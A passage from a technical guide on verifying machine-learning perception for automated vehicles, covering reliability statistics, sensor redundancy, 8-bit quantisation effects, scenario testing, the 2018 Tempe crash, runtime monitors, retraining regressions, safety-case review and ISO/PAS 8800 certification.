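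The estimate applies to an operational profile, meaning the mix of conditions in which the system will run. It assumes that this mix stays the same, that encounters are independent, and that the software version is fixed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also makes the last point. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) used a conservative Bayesian method to show how prior knowledge could reduce the test mileage needed. For Waymo, whose software changed during testing, they instead fitted trend models to 51 months of data on human takeovers, and concluded that such models could help plan tests.

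Salako and Muhammad found that a calculation that looks cautious can mislead. In their example, a safety monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. If the assessor knows whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, regaining 95% confidence can take around 10¹³ further correct decisions. If the log records only that the monitor failed, the calculation requires about a thousandth as many. A team should therefore record the type of every failure, since leaving it out can make the requirement too easy to meet.

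The other problem is that test outcomes may not be independent. If the assessor has any doubt about their independence, her worst-case confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero as the failure-free run gets longer, because a long spell of easy conditions could produce the same run. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this kind of dependence by treating the chance of a failure immediately after another failure as a separate unknown.

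### Sampling rare cases on purpose

Importance sampling makes rare encounters common in the test and corrects for this afterwards. Each result gets a weight equal to the encounter's probability on the road divided by its probability in the test. The estimated miss rate is the sum of the weights of all misses, divided by the number of encounters in the test.

Suppose fog at night accounts for one in 1,000 encounters on the road but half of those in the test. A miss there has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and a miss in other conditions has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The team can measure the miss rate in fog very precisely, but one unexpected miss in other conditions changes the estimate as much as 999 misses in fog. The method therefore works well only if the team already knows where most failures occur. It also needs reliable estimates of how often each condition occurs on the road and,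 for simulated tests, a realistic simulator.

BMW's framework uses a similar approach. In its worked example, a vehicle from the next lane partly blocks the car's own lane, which happens about once in 50 hours. Engineers re-enact this 1,000 times on a test track, taking the speeds, angles and positions from fleet data. They feed the measured sensor performance into 100,000 simulated encounters and find an injury probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. Dividing by 50 hours gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour, about ten times the total the example allows. The engineers therefore limit how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane.

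The numbers are illustrative, but BMW used the method for an approved system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The example's margin of error, about 20% of the injury probability, covers only the randomness of the simulation. Simulating more encounters would shrink that margin but would not improve the estimate of sensor performance, which would still come from 1,000 track runs. The framework recommends importance sampling for simulations that run the car's actual software, because these are too slow for millions of encounters.

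### Multiplying the failure rates of redundant sensors

Redundancy promises the largest saving. Another example in the framework has a camera, a radar and a lidar, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters they miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. The Bayesian formula gives miss rates of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake if two or more sensors miss, so if misses are independent the probability is

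p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure. Assuming independence reduces the data needed a hundredfold.

Now take just two sensors, each with miss rate p, where the car fails only if both miss. If their misses have correlation ρ, then

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

When p is small, ρ is roughly the probability that one sensor misses a pedestrian given that the other has. For p = 1/1,000, even a weak correlation overwhelms the product:

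| Correlation | Both sensors miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 |

A shared cause, such as darkness, is enough to correlate two sensors' failures. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of pedestrians at night and none by day, and a tenth of encounters happen at night. Each sensor then misses 0.1% of pedestrians overall, and multiplying the two averages gives a one-in-a-million chance that both miss the same pedestrian. But even if the sensors fail independently of each other at night, both miss one pedestrian in 10,000 then, which is one in 100,000 overall, or ten times the rate given by multiplying the averages.

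Using different types of sensors makes it less likely that they will all fail from the same cause, but doesn't rule it out. According to BMW's framework, radar and lidar can both have difficulty separating a stationary object from its background. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes further faults that arise before the software combines the sensors' data, such as frozen or delayed frames, and calibration errors that shift a sensor's measurements while it still appears to be working normally.

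Gottschalk and colleagues measured how often neural networks make mistakes on the same inputs. Two networks trained on the same images of handwritten letters had an error correlation of 0.71. Training them on separate images lowered it to 0.58, while changing the architecture or starting weights made almost no difference. Networks given views of three-dimensional digits from different angles had a correlation of about 0.25. These were toy tasks with high error rates, so the figures don't apply to a car's camera and radar. They do show that a team can't assume two networks' errors are independent just because it trained the networks separately.

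Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, because the team has to show that joint misses hardly ever happen.

The best reply is to look for common causes of failure, as BMW's framework does. It splits the data by each known cause, such as night, and multiplies the sensors' failure rates only within each part. It also trains the sensors' networks on separate datasets. Splitting the data gives the right answer in the night example, but it can't correct for a cause that nobody has identified, because that cause's effect is still averaged into the results.

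Berk and colleagues (2017) conclude that testing a redundant system is feasible if its errors are only weakly dependent. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), a study from the Technical University of Munich and Audi, includes the correlation between errors in its formula for the whole system, but lists the dependence between different sensor types as an open problem. It also describes a way to learn sensor error rates from disagreements between sensors, without labelled data. The advantage, according to *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth*, is that a carmaker could use recordings from its whole fleet. But if every sensor misses the same pedestrian, the sensors agree, and comparing them does not reveal the error.

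### When the test does not match the road

Every calculation so far assumes that the test encounters, after any reweighting, represent those on the road. Suppose a detector passes 30,000 encounters without a miss, but 1% of road encounters involve signs with wet snow on them, and the test included none of these. If the detector misses 20% of the snowy signs, its overall miss rate is at least 0.2%, which is 20 times the one in 10,000 that the test appeared to prove.

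More test data of the same kind would not show how the model performs in conditions the test left out. With no evidence about those conditions, the team has to allow for a miss in every encounter that involves them. To claim at most one miss in 10,000 encounters, it must therefore show that fewer than one encounter in 10,000 happens in untested conditions.

The team can check what share of road encounters is untested without knowing how well the detector performs. It records encounters at random times and places across the ODD, and people check whether each one fits a condition in the test. If 30,000 independent encounters all fit, the untested share is below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Checking the weather and the state of a sign takes much less work than drawing exact boxes. However, people can only check for differences they know to look for, and a detector may be affected by something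 they would never notice, such as an unusual reflective coating.

Narrowing the ODD also helps, provided the car can detect when it is leaving the ODD. BMW's system drives only in motorway traffic jams, where encounters vary far less than they do across all roads.

Another approach is to gather the missing evidence gradually on the road. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work by Bishop and colleagues in which a manufacturer starts with a small fleet and expands it as failure-free driving accumulates. Each stage exposes people to a limited risk and supports a slightly stronger safety claim for the next. The first stage still depends on evidence gathered before release, and a change in the software or the roads can invalidate the evidence from earlier stages.

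## Testing on the vehicle's hardware, in the vehicle and after retraining

York's developers build their stop-sign detector with TensorFlow, a standard machine-learning library. The car's small onboard computer needs a lighter library, TensorFlow Lite, whose compiler stores the detector's weights at lower precision. The car would therefore run a different model from the one that passed testing. To show that the converted detector still meets SR1, SR2 and SR3, Paterson and colleagues rerun the verification on the car's hardware. They also ask the team to log its assumptions about hardware, sensors and library versions and check them against the real platform. They give no results for the converted detector.

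Conversion has its own settings, and a team that adjusts them until the detector passes is using the verification data for development. Developers should therefore convert the model before they hand it over, so that the testers verify only the version the car will run.

### What lower precision does to a detector

Training usually stores each weight as a 32-bit number. Converting the weights to 8 bits, called quantisation, leaves only 256 possible values. The compiler chooses a step size for a group of numbers and rounds each number to the nearest step. It often runs the network on a few hundred calibration images to measure how large the numbers inside it become.

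Conversion to 8-bit numbers can round small values to zero when they share a step size with large ones. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) describes an extreme case in a camera system that measures cucumbers. Its detector outputs coordinates from 0 to 640 and confidence scores from 0 to 1 in one block, so the compiler gave both a step size of 7.71. A confidence of 0.85 is only 0.11 of a step and rounds to zero. The converted detector ran 2.4 times faster but detected nothing in any image. Better calibration could not have helped, because covering the range from 0 to 640 with 8 bits requires steps of at least 2.5, and any step above 1.7 rounds 0.85 to zero. Leaving the output layers unconverted solved the problem.

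Damage is usually harder to notice. *Hardware optimization on Android for inference of AI models* (2025) is close to York's case because it converts YOLOv8 detectors to LiteRT, the new name for TensorFlow Lite. Full 8-bit conversion lowered mAP by 6.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the size of the model. Dynamic conversion, which sets some of the step sizes while the model runs, lowered it by at most 0.1 points. A 6.5-point loss would take a stop-sign detector from an mAP of 0.95 to about 0.885, below York's minimum of 0.90.

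Conversion can also change which model is best. In *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, Karjol and Hanna (2026) trained a large and a small YOLOv8 model on 70,000 driving images from BDD100K and converted both.

| Model | mAP at 32 bits | mAP at 8 bits | Recall at 32 bits | Recall at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.595 | 0.456 | 0.554 | 0.416 |
| Small | 0.533 | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.421 |

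A team that chose between the two models before converting them would have picked the one that performed worse after conversion. Karjol and Hanna ran the converted models on a desktop graphics card, so results on a car's chip could differ again.

### Which objects lose most

Karjol and Hanna report separate scores for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but only before conversion, when the large model led the small one by 6 to 7 mAP points in all three groups. After conversion, the large model's overall score fell below the small model's, but the results do not show which group's score fell most.

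Converting a model to 8-bit precision can especially reduce its accuracy on small objects. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) found that the conversion cut a DETR detector's mAP from 0.42 to 0.24. Its score on small objects, which matters for detecting distant pedestrians, fell by 77% to 85%.

An average score can even improve while results for people get much worse. *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking* (2026) reports that a warehouse system's overall tracking score rose from 47.0% to 47.8% after partial conversion, while the average time it tracked a person without losing them fell from 60 seconds to 12. A similar drop would matter in a road vehicle because software that predicts where a pedestrian is going depends on an unbroken track.

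Some of the loss is easy to recover. In *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026), a ship detector for satellites lost about 8 points of recall after conversion but no precision, and a lower confidence threshold could largely make up for the lost recall. Developers should therefore set the threshold again on development data after conversion. They can then measure misses for each kind of road user at each distance, since the published figures do not cover this for 8-bit driving models.

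### Other chips, other images, other timing

Two computers can give different answers even when they run the same 8-bit model file. Shin tested one image classifier on several processors. At 32 bits, every pair of processors he compared agreed on all 1,000 images. At 8 bits, two processors agreed on all 1,000 if they used the same low-level arithmetic routines, but on only 958 to 965 if they did not. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but two different computers checking each other in a car could disagree on about 4% of images even when neither is faulty.

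Conversion can also fail without an error message. A Qualcomm chip used its own step sizes instead of those supplied with one model, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% while the model appeared to run normally. The choice of calibration images can also change a model's output. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted the same classifier twice with different sets of 256 images, and the two versions disagreed on 3.4% of test images. The team therefore has to archive the converted file as well as the recipe for making it.

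Image processing can do more harm than quantisation. In one of Shin's tests, resizing and cropping images differently changed accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, about nine times the effect of conversion. Shrinking the image is especially risky. In *Detect Anything in Real Time* (2026), reducing the input from 1,008 to 644 pixels cut average precision from 40.3 to 12.4 on small objects, but only from 70.7 to 65.4 on large ones. *RAMS* (2026) measured recall for vulnerable road users on a Jetson, a small computer for vehicles and robots. Recall was 59% with 640-pixel images and 24% with 320-pixel images, although the two versions probably also differed in network size.

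Timing needs a separate test on the car's computer. Shin found that 8-bit conversion doubled a model's speed on one processor but made it 1.8 times slower on another. In another test, software listed an accelerator as available but ran the model on the ordinary processor without warning, which took 11.83 ms per image instead of 0.41 ms. SMIRK's detector typically takes 22 ms. A similar slowdown would raise that to over 600 ms, in which time a car at 20 m/s would travel about 13 m.

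In a good integration test, engineers replay raw camera recordings through the complete processing chain on the car's computer, with every other program running, and compare each output box with the verified model's. They time the whole path from exposing the image to sending the brake command, because a detector can meet its own time limit even if images wait in a queue before reaching it.

### Thirty-eight scenarios for SMIRK

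Even if the converted detector meets its limits, the car can still brake too late, so the next tests cover the whole braking system. Borg and colleagues varied the pedestrian's starting side, distance, appearance, walking speed and walking direction, and the speed of the car. This gives 3 × 3 × 6 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 2,430 combinations, which they reduced to 25 by pairwise selection. Another 13 scenarios, selected from 324 combinations, used simple shapes that should not trigger braking. The team then repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in every numerical value.

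| Test | Pass condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 pedestrian scenarios | SMIRK starts emergency braking | All passed; the car still hit the pedestrian in two |
| 13 scenarios with shapes | SMIRK does not brake | All passed |
| 38 randomised variants | As above | All passed |
| Processing speed | At least 10 frames a second | Passed; the slowest frame took 51.6 ms |

A test passes if the car starts braking, so a collision can count as a pass. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian was 15 m away and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s and hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s.

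That second result needs an explanation. The car and pedestrian closed the gap in about a second, and in that time braking only as hard as in the first collision would have slowed the car by nearly 4 m/s. The team reports that SMIRK braked without delay, but it measured the delay from the moment the radar first reported an imminent collision. If the radar reported the pedestrian late, the measured delay would still be zero. Measuring from the moment the pedestrian becomes visible would show whether that happened.

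The scenarios are also less demanding than the plan suggests. In 13 of the 25, the car started at 6 m/s (22 km/h) or less, although the ODD allows 70 km/h. In about half, the recorded speed was outside the planned range. In scenario 6, for example, the planned speed was 15 to 20 m/s, but the recorded speed was 3.73 m/s. Some planned pairs of conditions were therefore not tested, in addition to the pairs that 25 scenarios could not cover.

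Random variation adds less to the tests than it appears to. A parameter set to zero stays at zero when it is changed by 10%, so a standing pedestrian stays still and one in the middle of the road stays in the middle. The variants also did not reveal the anomaly detector's rejections of the construction worker. If each run with him had a 9% chance of failing, the four planned runs and their four variants would all pass 47% of the time.

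### When the model is wrong and the car is right

SMIRK's camera image is 752 pixels wide and covers 45 degrees. A child 75 m away is about 5 pixels wide and 14 tall. If the detector draws a box of 3 by 11 pixels inside the true one, the IoU is 33/70, or 0.47, so testers record a false positive. But at that distance one pixel is about 8 cm, so no edge of the box is off by more than 25 cm. The radar supplies the distance, and braking for the child would be correct.

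At a quarter of the distance, the child fills about 20 by 56 pixels. A box again 2 pixels too narrow and 3 too short has an IoU of 0.85 and counts as correct. The 0.5 threshold is therefore much stricter for distant pedestrians, for reasons unrelated to braking.

Borg and colleagues use "false positive" only for the model's errors and "ghost braking" only for the car's. Teams need to count both, because model errors are common enough to reveal the model's weaknesses, and system tests show which of those errors change what the car does.

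### Making a simulation credible

SMIRK was built to run in a simulator, so its tests took place in the environment where it will be used. A team developing a system for a real car first has to show that simulated results predict real ones. Under the EU's 2022 rules on automated driving systems, this means justifying the simulation's capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose.

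The central evidence comes from matched runs, in which engineers drive a sample of scenarios on a test track, reproduce them in the simulator and check whether the differences in measurements fall within tolerances they set beforehand. The measurements need to agree in individual runs as well as on average. If, over 30 pairs, the simulated car stops 0.2 m too early on average but the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 m, individual results could easily be 3 m out. SMIRK missed the pedestrian by 1 m in one scenario and by 3 m in another, and with that margin of error neither could count as a safe stop.

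Each part of the simulation should be compared separately with its real counterpart, because errors in different parts can cancel. A simulated camera that makes pedestrians too easy to see could offset simulated brakes that are too weak. To check the camera, engineers can recreate real approaches to pedestrians in the simulator and see whether the detector misses the same pedestrians. Images that look realistic to people may still be inadequate, because a detector may respond to rendering details that people don't notice.

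Radar is harder to judge by eye. Borg and colleagues gave all pedestrians one radar signature and all shapes another, a simple sphere, and they acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. The matched runs also limit where the simulation can serve as evidence, because agreement on a dry track in daylight does not make simulated rain credible.

### The crash in Tempe

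On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the car's perception system had detected in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

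| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 | Other object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

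The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. The car was travelling at about 20 m/s and was roughly 110 m away at the first detection, and a comfortable stop from that speed takes 67 m. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept treating a person who was steadily crossing the road as a new object that had not moved. The design also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing.

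When Uber's software finally recognised the danger, it held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent reactions to false alarms. The car began to slow 0.2 seconds before impact and hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h). Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17.

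The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator looking at a phone instead of watching the road, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. Testers can still learn from the perception failure, even though the operator was meant to catch such failures.

A test of recall on single frames could have missed this fault, because the system detected an object almost throughout. Scoring the class labels would have revealed the confusion between vehicle and bicycle, but not that this confusion erased the record of her movement. A track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle across the road would have exposed both problems, but only if someone had thought of that scenario and required a correct path prediction while the car was still at least 67 m away.

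A cheaper test doesn't require such foresight. Engineers feed the tracking software the positions of any object crossing the road, switch its class label at random, and check that the predicted path hardly changes. Uber's software would have failed this test with any crossing object. A test against the software's specification would not have caught the one-second delay, because the designers intended it. To find that problem, a reviewer would have had to ask how far the car travels in one second.

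### Monitors that watch the detector

Some failures will get past every test, so many systems include a runtime monitor, which checks for signs of trouble while the car is driving. In the Tempe crash, a rule that raised an alarm after the system had changed its classification of an object several times would have triggered no later than 2.7 seconds before impact, when the car was about 54 m away. The car could have stopped in 39 m, assuming a half-second delay and hard braking at 7 m/s².

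SMIRK's anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then rebuild it. The first half reduces the cropped picture of a detected pedestrian to 1,024 numbers, about 3% of the original. The second half reconstructs the picture from them. The software then calculates the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels:

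error = (1/n) × Σ (original − rebuilt)²

The monitor should reconstruct images like those in the training data well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK rejects a detection if the reconstruction error exceeds 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical difference of about 6% of the range per pixel. The team chose the threshold so that the monitor would reject about as many tuning images as there were images of cylinders in the tuning set.

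At close range, the monitor could not reliably distinguish cylinders from pedestrians because the errors for the two overlapped. Borg and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of close-up training images. They compared using the monitor at all distances with using it only beyond 10, 20 or 30 m. It separated the objects best beyond 30 m, but that limit would have left more of the approach unchecked, so they chose 10 m. At closer distances, SMIRK relies on the detector and its hand-written rules to reject a shape.

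An autoencoder measures how unfamiliar a picture is, not whether the detector is wrong. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested how well monitors could separate photographs in which YOLOv8 had missed a person from those in which it had found everyone. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, three methods that look for unfamiliar inputs scored between 52 and 54. A monitor trained on examples of the detector's misses scored 93.

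That monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of a large general vision model. YOLOv8 found 84.5% of people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. In rain, snow and fog, the gain was much smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. Part of the monitor's advantage over the other methods comes from training on labelled failures, which they did not have. Running a second large model on every frame may also be too slow for a car.

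The monitor also raised a false alarm on 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. At ten images a second, that is one false alarm every two seconds on average. A car cannot brake for each one, so it has to combine alarms over time. *TRIM* (2026) tested monitors for a lidar detector on nuScenes. A monitor that used several successive frames predicted missed objects better than an otherwise matched monitor that used a single frame.

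Written rules produce fewer false alarms but cover less. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) required a simulated car's detector to keep its confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames for any pedestrian within 30 m. In 100 difficult drives the detector failed this requirement 31 times, and the rule-based monitor caught 29 of the failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives, a result still compatible with a false-alarm rate of one in 28 drives.

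The rule applied only to objects that the detector had labelled as pedestrians. It missed two failures in which the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. It also could not have caught someone the detector never found. A monitor can catch such a person only with another source of information, such as a radar echo with no matching detection.

### A better average with new mistakes

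Most of this work has to be repeated after retraining, including choosing the threshold, and retraining also changes the internal features that some monitors use. Paterson and colleagues use the same deployment process for every update as for the first release. An update may separately need official approval.

A new version usually misses some people whom the old one detected. In this invented example, both versions face the same 10,000 encounters:

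| | New version detects | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version detects** | 9,850 | 50 |
| **Old version misses** | 70 | 30 |

If retraining reduces the number of people a model misses in a test from 100 to 80, the average would show a 20% improvement. It would not show that the new version may miss 50 people whom the old version detected. If 40 of those 50 are children at dusk, the update may have made the car more dangerous for children.

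The closest measurement comes from converting a model to 8 bits rather than retraining it. One of the 8-bit classifiers that Rane tested corrected 102 of the original model's errors on 7,854 images but made 114 new ones, so accuracy fell by only 0.15 points. Retraining changes the weights far more than rounding does, so it could easily switch more predictions between right and wrong.

Rane also offers a way to detect changed decisions using only 200 images. He picked the images on which the original model had the smallest gap between its first and second choices, and counted any change of answer on them as a warning. This check flagged all 40 image-model conversions that had changed at least 0.5% of decisions, and raised no false alarms on the 27 that had changed none. Conversions that preserved accuracy mostly changed such close calls, but those that badly damaged the model also changed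 confident answers, so the check can supplement a full test but cannot replace it.

A release rule for a retrained pedestrian detector could combine five checks. Here a miss means the system does not recognise a pedestrian in time to stop. The slices cover children, night scenes, partly hidden people and people in high-visibility clothing.

| Check | Data | Rule for release |
|---|---|---|
| Known failures | Every encounter behind an earlier fix | No misses |
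| Regression | 4,750 encounters per slice that the old version handled | At most one miss per slice |
| Close calls | 200 encounters nearest the confidence threshold | Engineers review every changed result |
| Requirement | 15,500 fresh encounters | At most three misses |
| Whole system | All system scenarios, on the car's computer | No new collision and no higher impact speed |

Passing the regression check shows with 95% confidence that, in each slice, the new version loses fewer than one in 1,000 of the encounters the old one handled. A version that loses one in 20,000 has about a 91% chance of passing in all four slices. The requirement check, which supports the limit of one miss in 2,000, needs new data each time. The team can reuse the other sets because they are used to find reversals, not to estimate a miss rate.

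The team should set these numbers before retraining and should not let gains in one slice offset losses in another. But blocking an update leaves the old version on the road, with the 70 misses that the new one would have prevented. If the old version has a serious defect, the harm from those misses can outweigh the new errors. Someone outside the development team should then be able to grant an exception, with the new errors listed in the safety case and a limit on where the function may operate until developers fix them.

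## How an independent assessor reviews the argument

Before release, an assessor who did not help build the model decides whether the evidence supports the claim that it is safe enough. York draws its argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way of diagramming a safety case. The boxes in the diagram have six roles.

| Element | Contents | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement the team has to support | The detector satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment |
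| Strategy | How smaller claims support a larger one | Argue about development and deployment separately |
| Context | Documents that fix the meaning of the claim | ODD description; system and architecture report 2.04 |
| Assumption | Something the argument takes as true | The vehicle safety analysis found the right requirements |
| Justification | The reason for a choice | Why a minimum mAP of 0.90 is enough |
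| Evidence | A result or record | Test results on the verification data |

The context box gives the version number of the architecture report. If the team moves the camera and issues version 2.05, the assessor can see that the argument is still based on the old camera position.

The assumption needs the most care, because nobody has to prove it inside the model's safety case. It leaves the safety case for the whole vehicle to establish whether detecting a sign in 95% of frames is enough. An assessor who sees only the model's case can't judge that, so she has to read both cases or find out who is reviewing the vehicle's.

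AMLAS supplies these diagrams as patterns, with blanks in curly brackets for each project to fill in. Patterns save work and help a team avoid omitting claims, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous. A team can also fill every blank with the title of a document that does not support the claim, so the assessor has to read the documents.

### The claims about training

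The model-learning pattern starts from the claim that the model's development was sufficient, given constraints such as cost and computing resources. Four smaller claims support this claim.

Claim G4.5 is that the type of model is appropriate for the safety requirements. The assessor looks for the alternatives the team considered and the data it used to compare them.

Claim G4.6 is that the model's parameters are appropriate. Nobody can give a reason for each of 7.5 million weights, so the evidence must cover the settings people chose, such as the learning rate, and how training produced the weights. Hawkins and colleagues ask the team to show that it tuned the parameters appropriately and to record how it arrived at them.

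Claim G4.7 is that the development process is appropriate. It covers the decisions in each round of training and the choice of software tools.

These claims about type, parameters and process all rest on the development log, which the developers wrote. If the log leaves out failed attempts, all three claims lose support. The assessor can check it by picking a few entries at random and asking the team to reproduce them, for example by recalculating a test score from archived weights. She can also compare its dates with the history of the code, because a log written from memory at the end of a project is much weaker evidence than one kept during the project.

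Claim G4.2 is that the selected model meets its requirements on the internal test data. The pattern requires both the test results and a justification that they are good enough to support the claim. A score of 0.91 is a test result but not a justification, so the team should also state how many candidate models it tried and how many different signs the images show.

### The claims about verification

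The verification pattern applies to each machine-learning requirement, so York needs separate evidence for MLR1 and MLR2. The team can use testing, formal proof or both, but must justify its choice.

Claim G5.2 is that verification was independent of development. Hawkins and colleagues want more independence for more critical models, from separate data up to separate teams or organisations. In their 2021 guidance, the evidence for this claim is a log of the measures that kept the verification data away from developers. In the 2025 diagrams, the same reference letters refer to a "verification data justification". A document explaining why the images are suitable doesn't show who had access to them, so an assessor should still ask for the log.

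Claim G5.9 is that the test data are sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement. Because the claim covers the requirement's intent, the assessor can object to a test that meets the wording but not the purpose, such as one that uses thousands of frames of the same few signs.

Claim G5.6 states that the test platform represents the one in the vehicle. The 2021 guidance does not develop this claim. An assessor can start by checking that the model file that was tested is identical to the one in the vehicle, then compare the software libraries and image processing on the two platforms. If the team uses formal proof, a similar claim applies to the mathematics. For example, a proof about haze needs an argument that the haze formula resembles fog.

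### What the assessor works from

ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on assurance arguments, including how to evaluate them, and an annex with an example. The assessor reads the documents the standard calls work products, which Hawkins lists for each phase. Work on requirements produces a definition of the inputs the model must handle, the safety requirements, and the known weaknesses and the conditions in which they appear. Work on data produces a dataset specification, evidence from each step, and a safety analysis of the dataset. Testing produces a verification report and then a validation report on whether the AI system meets its safety requirements inside the vehicle.

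York's published case is deliberately incomplete and omits the list of known weaknesses, the safety analysis of the dataset and the validation report. In a real review, missing documents would be the first findings because they are the easiest problems to spot.

ISO 26262 has its own checks, called confirmation measures. A confirmation review examines an important document such as the safety case, an audit examines the process, and a functional safety assessment evaluates whether the vehicle function is safe. The standard grades the reviewer's independence from I0 to I3. I0 recommends that someone other than the author do the check, and I1 requires it. I2 requires a reviewer from another team who reports to a different manager. I3 requires a reviewer who is independent of the author's department in management, resources and release authority, though the reviewer can still work for the same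 company.

The degree of independence required depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. Engineers derive the level from how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. For a frequent situation with potentially fatal injuries, the level is D if the driver can't control the outcome and B if the driver easily can. At level D, the functional safety assessment requires I3 independence, but at level B the assessment itself is only recommended. A function therefore gets less independent scrutiny when engineers count on an attentive driver.

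Risks too low for any level get the label QM (quality management), which means ordinary quality procedures are enough. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues warn in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) that companies often exclude QM-rated AI components from rigorous safety evaluation. Their example is a hands-off driving feature that switches on because the perception system wrongly classifies the road as suitable. An analysis under ISO 26262 rated this failure QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. But when the failure was analysed under ISO 21448, it was found that it could cause severe injuries and that drivers would not always find it easy to control, so the risk needed further assessment.

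The example comes from engineers at Qualcomm and involves no real accident. The gap is still plausible because ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and this system was not malfunctioning. An assessor who finds a perception model rated QM should ask for the ISO 21448 analysis before accepting that the model needs no independent review.

UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of that case. It also lists topics the case must address and common mistakes to avoid, which the assessor can use to find omissions. SMIRK is a driver-assistance system, so UL 4600 does not apply to it, but an assessor could still use the lists.

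None of these standards gives the assessor a pass mark for a detector. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) reports that a new international project under joint Chinese and American leadership aims to set measurable indicators. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, cites a limit of one failure per 10,000 operating hours, which engineers would divide among the AI subsystems. At an average of 30 mph and 20 stop signs per 1,000 miles, a car passes 6,000 stop signs in 10,000 hours. Even if the entire allowance went to missed stop signs, the detector could miss only one in 6,000.

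### What a certificate covers

A process certificate shows that an auditor found suitable procedures at a company, such as a rule for keeping test data separate. It does not show that a particular project followed the rule or that the resulting model detects enough pedestrians. A judgment on a trained model has to identify the exact weights, threshold, hardware, ODD, limits and results. It lapses when developers retrain the model, while a process certificate can remain valid through many retrainings.

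The ISO/PAS 8800 certificates that companies have announced are for processes. In April 2025, the German testing company DEKRA certified the development process of MUNIK, a Chinese automotive safety firm (MUNIK, 2025). Three months later, SGS-TÜV Saar certified the carmaker Geely's "newly established safety process architecture" (SGS, 2025). TÜV Rheinland (2026) completed its first certification under the standard in August 2026, for the management processes of a development centre at the carmaker Dongfeng.

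Certifiers also sell product assessments. SGS's *Introducing ISO PAS 8800 Functional Safety for AI in Road Vehicles* (2025) lists product, process and personnel certification, and TÜV Rheinland lists product assessments separately from management audits. In the same list, TÜV Rheinland acknowledges that the standard's requirements "are not always clearly defined", so two certifiers could reasonably require different evidence.

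Anyone relying on a certificate should also ask whether the certifier has other commercial ties to the company, such as advising it. For example, SGS calls Geely a key partner of SGS-TÜV Saar, which sells consulting and training as well as assessments. This is not evidence of a lenient audit.

Certificates under other rules should be read the same way. In October 2026, TÜV SÜD issued Mobileye a certificate for automatic emergency braking. Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026) reports that the audit covered the development process and its compliance with ISO 21448. A buyer could easily mistake the certificate for an assessment of the braking system itself.

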